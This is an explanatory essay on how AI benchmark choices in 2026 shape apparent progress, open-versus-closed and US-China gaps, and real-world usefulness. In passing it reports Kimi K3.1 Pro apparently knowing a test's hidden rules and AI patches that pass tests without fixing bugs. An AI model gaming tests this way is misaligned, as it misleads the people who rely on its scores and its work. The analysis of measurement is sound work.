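- Find out whether anyone other than the benchmark's owner has audited the tasks.

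## How does the choice of benchmark change the apparent pace of progress?

Open-weight models appeared to fall much further behind closed ones on 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. Artificial Analysis had dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three others. Tests with private tasks or answers made up 60% of the new index, up from 45%.

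The highest score had also fallen since the summer. In August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63 points under version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Opus 5's score had already dropped to 51 in September, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3. The table shows five models' scores across the year's revisions.

| Model | Before mid-June | v4.1 and v4.1.1 (June to August) | v4.3 (September) | v5 (October) |
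|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |

The index is an average of test scores, and each revision replaces tests that the leading models have nearly mastered with harder ones, so most scores fall even though none of these models got worse. The top published scores from April to October were 60, 65, 60, 63, 53 and 58, which look like six months without progress when plotted together.

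A revision can also change how models rank. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in September, but version 5 put them eight points apart. Astra led both tests in the new science category, which makes up a quarter of the index, and version 5 dropped SciCode, on which Fable had done better. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index to put models released years apart on one scale.

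### Which gap between open and closed models is right?

The 12-point gap depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

The 26-point figure is the relevant one for someone who wanted to run a model on their own computers that day. The 12-point figure is more informative for judging how far behind the developers are, since a delay between launch and release has little to do with ability. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it promised to release the weights 11 days after the launch, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

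The old 3-point open-weight gap was probably too small, because several of the tests behind it no longer separated strong models well. But some of the increase to 12 points comes from a change in scale. Version 5 also widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest reasoning effort from 20 points to 29, and doubled the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol from 10 to 20. If the open-weight gap had grown by the same proportions, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6.

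The rest comes from what the new tests measure, and their difficulty probably mattered more than whether they were private. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond, both of which are public. Multiplied by their weights in the index, those leads account for almost 7 of the 12 points. The scores therefore only partly support the theory that the private tests were responsible because open-weight developers had trained for the public ones.

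The measured gap between open-weight and closed models shrinks as open-weight models improve on familiar tests, and widens again when the tests change. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 six points behind GPT-5.5. After the June revision of the tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the same two models 12 points apart. Kimi K3 came out in July and scored 57, three points below Fable 5's June score of 60.

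The 12-point estimate is the best of the three for difficult work, but the old gap may be closer to what a user would notice on routine tasks that both kinds of model can do.

### Measuring the gap in months

Measuring how much earlier a closed model reached the same level as an open-weight model avoids the problem that the value of a point changes. This lag depends only on release dates and on which models score higher, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

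An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or 7 points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Because Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new results arrive, its later figures put those two models only about 3 points apart. The estimates in months are easier to compare than those in points.

They still depend on the index, however. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks the gap, uses version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with GPT-5.4, which gives a lag of 3.4 months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 152, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months earlier, according to data from Epoch AI. The uncertainty in GLM-5.2's score could change the second lag by a month or so, but probably not enough to make the two agree.

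### Has China caught up?

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the same problems affect comparisons between China and the United States. In its 2026 report on the previous year, Stanford HAI concluded that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely". On the ECI, however, the best American model at the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, while the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 146.5. OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese score seven and a half months before DeepSeek reached it.

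The ECI gap then narrowed. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about 5 points behind Fable 5 and a little over four months after the first American model reached that level. On individual tests from October and November, the gap ranges from a small Chinese lead to an American lead of 31 points.

| Test | Leading American model | Chinese open-weight model | American lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
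| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 65.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67.2% | −2.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5, 99.4% | Kimi K3, 97.5% | 1.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | 18 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 29 |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 31 |

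The first two rows are the weakest evidence because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to know hidden rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and frontier models had saturated SWE-Bench Pro V2 when it came out. The American lead is large on the harder tests, especially in science. It is fair to call Chinese models competitive on well-specified software tasks, but a general claim that they have caught up would need better results on the last four tests.

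### How a scale bends the curve

Even on a single benchmark, steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough followed by a standstill, because scores change slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. The table shows an invented example in which models gain 14 ECI points every year. It applies Epoch AI's S-shaped formula to two equally difficult tests, one with WeirdML's gradual slope and one with ARC-AGI's steep slope.

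| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Gradual test | Steep test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1 | −14 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +14 | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | +28 | 90% | 99.7% |

On the steep test, models seem hopeless in year 1, improve sharply in year 2 and stop improving in year 4, while the same models improve at a fairly even pace on the gradual test. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 79% between March and November 2026, and a steep scale probably explains some of that jump. The benchmark's scoring rule squares a model's efficiency, which makes moderately inefficient play look very poor.

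A time horizon has no ceiling of this kind, but it grows exponentially, so METR's chart curves steeply upwards on a linear scale. The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The next table compares the change in each measure from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. The last column shows how long each change would take at that measure's usual pace. For METR, this is based on its two estimates of the doubling time for recent models, 89 and 131 days.

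| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change | Time at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon | 293 min | 719 min | 145% longer | 4 to 6 months |
| METR 80% horizon | – | – | about 40% longer | 1.5 to 2 months |
| ECI | 150.0 | 155.0 | 5 points | 4 months |

An increase of 145% and one of 5 points both amount to roughly four months of ordinary progress or a little more, although the first sounds enormous and the second trivial. Choosing between the 50% and 80% horizons makes a bigger difference here than choosing between METR and Epoch AI. By the 80% horizon, Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the ordinary pace.

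Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 had equal ratings in Arena's text ranking in November, which would show no progress between them, but they are about 19 points apart on the ECI.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines this question using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve using only data from before a cut-off, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months of results, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

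Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, they gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

Epoch AI also checked whether developers had simply begun to release models more often, which can look like faster progress. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases, and its main conclusions held each time.

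WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have recently done little to train models for these conditions, which may explain the result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real acceleration.

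The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier in these fields, as it does for METR's original tasks. It also makes results cheaper to grade, so benchmarks are most plentiful where training works best. The acceleration is probably real for this kind of work, but the study can't show that models improved any faster at jobs such as managing people or choosing a research direction.

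The study also doesn't establish exactly what caused the change or how it will continue. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the time reasoning models appeared. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well as the two straight lines. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because the two lines imply steady progress from now on, while some of the other curves keep getting steeper.

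More recent results are above the straight line. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and at 14 points a year the record would have reached about 168 by November. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, lists the November record as 174. This could be a second acceleration, but the two scores come from different versions of the data. GPT-4 scored 126 in the earlier version and 122 in the later one. Epoch AI acknowledges that its original method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual.

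### Does any measure have equal units?

All these comparisons assume that a given distance on the chart represents the same amount of progress everywhere. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026), Lizka argued that looking for speed-ups in benchmark scores is meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and that most don't. In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis extended this criticism to every common measure of AI.

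Lewis describes two steps from a score to the thing people care about, first to the skill the test measures and then to general ability. For a sprinter both steps are short, so someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Running speed also helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better, and nobody has a scale for how much better Zidane was than an average professional. Tests can often put footballers, or AI models, in roughly the right order without showing how far apart they are.

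A small rise in a benchmark score can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all. In Lewis' examples, an autopilot is useless until it eliminates nearly all its errors, so only the last fraction of a percent counts. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it succeeded only occasionally, and going from 90% to 99% would matter much less.

Elo-style ratings have consistent units, because a 100-point lead always means the same chance of winning, but they only measure winning. A chess engine that never loses to a human isn't infinitely better at chess, since part of its advantage is avoiding mistakes.

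An exponentially growing time horizon could reflect steady growth in ability, even though time seems the most natural unit for measuring progress. Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables may need ten times as long as an adult for one sum, and an ordinary adult might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, but few people would conclude that their abilities differ by the same factors. METR's results fit this reading, because each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on its tasks.

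If hours were units of ability, one update of Claude would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, because Opus 4.5's time horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. This is a good argument against describing a doubled horizon as doubled ability. It applies less to METR's usual chart, which has a logarithmic scale on which each doubling is an equal step.

Epoch AI considers the ECI's slope meaningless as a number but says that a change in slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down. But Lewis points out that reasoning models arrived at the same time as a wave of new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index increasingly consists of tests that suit these models, its slope will increase even if their broader ability grows as steadily as before.

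Two findings fit this explanation. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, on average. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the score starts to rise faster at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore show the same artefact instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single test that stayed the same, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, which seems right because a real acceleration would produce most of the same patterns.

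Recalculating the ECI using only benchmarks older than the model being scored could test the idea. If the 2024 break disappeared, the new tests would be its likely cause. The essay's author expects the break to shrink only slightly, so the disagreement with Epoch AI may be more about how to interpret the scores than about whether the trend changed.

### The replies

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* ends with responses from readers, which were mostly friendly. One said that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the criticism. That may be true of researchers, but reports about their work often omit the qualification.

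Another reader argued, much as Lewis had, that the ECI and time horizons measure the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is an exponential on the other. This resolves the apparent contradiction between the two charts but doesn't show which has the right shape.

In a third reply, a reader defended imperfect scales by pointing to temperature. Different thermometers disagree between their calibration points, and a one-degree change is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers cope by deciding which outcome they need to predict, building a model from what they can measure, and checking it continually. For AI, the reader suggested asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

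Lewis also prefers specific questions, and regards economic measures as the least bad general summary because people already care about their units. But extrapolating these measures can still mislead. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Despite this criticism, we can still use scores to rank models and estimate how many months one lags behind another, because neither requires every point on the scale to represent the same gain in ability. Equal units are necessary for claims that AI is twice as good or that one leap was larger than another, and for any claim of acceleration based on a single index.

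### How results change forecasts and opinions

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February led her to raise that prediction to more than 100 hours.

*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gave reasons beyond the headline figure. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra added that people can divide very long projects into shorter ones, so an agent that masters 80-hour tasks might be able to handle much larger projects.

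The revision also affected a more consequential forecast, Cotra's 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had called that a bit high, but after the new result Cotra again thought it was about right.

Cotra's revised forecast of the time horizon looks too high so far. In the latest reports, the horizon is about a work week, which is closer to Cotra's first forecast. The comparison is rough because METR's newer tasks are different, but Cotra may have revised the forecast too much in response to one surprising result on a nearly saturated test.

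The same result also alarmed people who follow AI closely. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from late February, said their mood had gone from feverish to panicked. One METR researcher wrote to old college friends that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Another, Joel Becker, had stopped paying into a pension because of the trend in AI, but he also told Sky News that METR was increasingly nervous about its own measurements.

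The report explained the 50% success rate and the wide uncertainty well, but it also described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which is the error Lewis warns about.

Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues' original version of the ECI suggested that the later step might have been twice as large. They thought people might have noticed it less because developers had released many models in between, but they also had little data on the oldest models. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the index's units don't correspond to what people mean by progress.

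Opinions of Chinese and open-weight models have both risen and fallen. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios reported that it had stunned the AI world, and quoted a commentator who thought American developers were "clearly worried", citing their chief executives' lobbying against open-weight models. That lobbying is at best indirect evidence of how good Kimi was. Axios also warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

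In April, Artificial Analysis described open-weight models as progressing alongside closed ones, and in October it announced that open-weight models had fallen further behind. Yet the best open-weight score on the ECI had risen from 151 in April to 157 in July, slightly more than the best closed-model score had gained in the four months before April.

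## Do higher scores mean more useful work?

Employers mainly want to know whether a higher-scoring model will get more work done. Some benchmarks try to answer this by taking their tasks from real jobs.

### Tests built from office work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A model and a professional each complete the task. A grader from the same occupation then compares the two results without knowing which is the model's, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

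In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

GPT-5.4's 83% score on GDPval doesn't mean it could do 83% of a professional's job. Each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and the model delivers its work once. In most jobs, somebody has to find out what the client wants and revise the work after the client has seen it. The score also doesn't show how bad the other 17% are, and a legal brief that cites an invented case is much worse than a dull one.

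Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on 220 of the tasks. A panel of models compares each model's work with other models' work, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. This is much cheaper than hiring professionals, but it leaves out the most useful part of GDPval, the comparison with a person, so a model could rank first with work that no employer would accept.

AA-Briefcase comes closer to a long project. Each of its four scenarios is a business problem that lasts several weeks, with two to five tasks per week. The agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. Artificial Analysis grades the result against a list of criteria and also assesses the quality of the analysis and the presentation.

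But the agent never works through a whole project. It does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, and later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier documents. This is fair, because one early mistake would otherwise ruin every later score. It also means the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own bad early decisions, which is a large part of what makes real projects hard. The agent also can't ask questions or get feedback, so it has to write down its assumptions instead.

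The judge checks the finished work against the criteria without access to the files the work cites. Artificial Analysis tells the judge not to fail an item merely because it can't open a source. A report could therefore pass even if it cites a real file for a claim the file doesn't contain, unless one of the criteria covers that claim.

Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These are one research group's standards, but the result shows that the best model available may still not be good enough for a particular job.

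### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software is a good field for checking benchmarks against practice, because project maintainers already review other people's code. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions partly depend on taste. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

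Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests, so strict maintainers can't fully explain the gap.

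The test results also didn't show differences in code quality between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed nearly the same number of the 95 tasks (63, 61 and 60). But the maintainers found fewer code quality problems in Sonnet 4.5's patches than in Opus 4's, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore a bigger improvement on Opus 4 than its three extra passes suggested.

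The evidence that usefulness grew more slowly than scores is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of slower growth.

The study probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would be at work. The models had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and developers have since had a benchmark, FrontierCode, that gives no credit for code a maintainer wouldn't merge.

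### Are people faster with AI?

A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save time if a programmer can fix it quickly. To find out whether it does, researchers have to time people working with and without AI.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and those tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a respectable benchmark score did not guarantee that a model would save experts time.

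Those models are long out of date. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

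One participant told METR (2026) that doing too much by hand was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Reluctance to work without AI tools is some evidence that they had become useful, but developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

METR's latest design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

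This is the most direct evidence so far that a better-scoring model helps people do more. Fable 5 came out four months after Opus 4.6, and METR's time horizon doubles in roughly that time, so working speed rose nearly as much as the time horizon. However, working speed and time horizon are different measures, and this result comes from one task in a small pilot. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the agent can measure the script's running time after every change. The pilot can't show how fast either group would have been without AI.

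Speed can also increase more than value does. If an agent lets a researcher make charts with almost no effort, the researcher may produce ten when two were enough. Making all ten by hand would have taken a long time, so the speedup is large, but the extra eight add little value. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

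### OpenAI's record of its own work

Another way to measure usefulness is to count how often agents finish the work people actually give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, its agents completed the following shares of research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
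| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI estimated that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because the 25% includes only tasks the agents finished alone. The Rundown AI noted that in OpenAI's previous report, from September, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Many of the other 75% may also have succeeded after a little help.

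EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison with March and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But they may also have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would exaggerate it. The task lengths are estimates too, and outsiders can't check any of the figures.

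Even so, the success rates are far below what METR's chart would suggest. For a model with a 40-hour time horizon and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, METR's formula predicts about 89% success on three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of about that length.

### A 33-fold gap

Naam, a writer who follows AI forecasts, used these records in November to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. For the same models, 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal record implied, and 41 times as long as Google's implied. Naam took Google's record from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

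In a second comparison, the best model on 1 September had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 33-fold gap is the fairer comparison because it matches the models on both sides.

All the long horizons in these comparisons are estimated from ECI scores, because METR ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models directly. The estimates use the relationship between ECI scores and horizons in earlier models. Horizons grow exponentially as ECI scores rise, so a small error in the score or in the relationship becomes a large error in hours.

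METR's own measurements provide a rough check. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour in February. If the best model's horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would have reached about four hours by September, far less than 26.7 hours. The conversion therefore probably accounts for much of the 133-fold gap. Even without the conversion, a large gap would remain, because four hours is 20 times as long as 12 minutes.

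Familiarity with the code may explain another part of the gap. METR's human testers are new to the projects they work on, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. In its original 2025 paper, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a task it lists as 12 minutes long could take one of METR's testers anywhere from one hour to more than three. That would close most of the gap, but METR made this comparison on only a handful of issues, and OpenAI may have had a less experienced person in mind.

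### What if some tasks are impossible?

Naam also considers the objection that OpenAI's researchers may ask for things no agent could do. METR's tasks all have a known way to succeed, but a researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, or to use data it has no permission to open. Impossible requests lower the success rate at every task length, and they reduce the 80% horizon the most. If more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% on a typical mix of tasks.

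We can estimate how much this could matter by fitting METR's formula to the four percentages OpenAI reported, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The last row of the table assumes that a quarter of the tasks were impossible and gives the horizon for the rest. The quarter is an invented figure, because the actual share of impossible tasks in OpenAI's set is unknown.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
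|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks possible | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80%, all tasks possible | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
| 80%, a quarter impossible | 22 min | 58 min | 2.6-fold |

These numbers are very rough, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% horizons refer to tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two groups. But the October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, which suggests that the method isn't wildly inaccurate.

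The objection only partly defends the benchmarks as measures of ability. Impossible tasks on this scale would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about nine-fold. A manager still gets no finished work from an impossible task, whoever is to blame, so the lower figure is the right one for predicting how much an agent will get done.

The objection is a bigger problem for Naam's other main claim, that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The table shows the same slow growth at 80% if every task was possible. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, and so did the 80% horizon when a quarter of the tasks were set aside. Growth of 2.6-fold in seven months means doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than the rate on METR's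 chart.

OpenAI's record gives good reason to doubt that agents can do a day's work unsupervised, but it is much weaker evidence that they are improving slowly. Success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, and only a large change in method or delegation could explain the whole increase.

### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work. Anthropic's agents may be much better at real tasks, in which case the records of OpenAI and Google would not describe the frontier.

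This is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the ECI. If Anthropic's models were many times more useful than OpenAI's despite similar scores, benchmarks would be an even worse guide to useful work than Naam believes. Astra and Fable 5.2 also both fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard.

The best public evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from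 AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power kept growing at the same rate while overall progress doubled, methods must have improved two to three times as fast.

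But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of new methods takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain.

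The agreement between 10 and 12 is limited evidence that either figure is right. The staff's figure is a self-report, and self-reports were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Cotra's figure depends on the assumption about labour and experiments, and on a doubling that METR measured with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, a benchmark index. If higher scores overstate how much more useful new models are, the doubling is overstated too.

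### Useful without being reliable

A success rate of 46% can be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks. OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, although EconoTimes noted that part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. When asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

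Merged code is stronger evidence than either of these. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026, and used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates.

These changes were all merged, so they avoid the main weakness of SWE-bench scores. However, AI models produced the time estimates, and the project belongs to a company with a strong incentive to use agents heavily. Merging more code also doesn't necessarily make the software better.

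Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of sudden change, made that point about the whole software industry. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release new versions moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off, and code quality and burnout have worsened. Narayanan expects people to hand over any task they can specify clearly and spend their own time on the work between those tasks, which would remain the bottleneck. The open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added cover some of that work, but in most benchmarks someone has already decided what needs doing.
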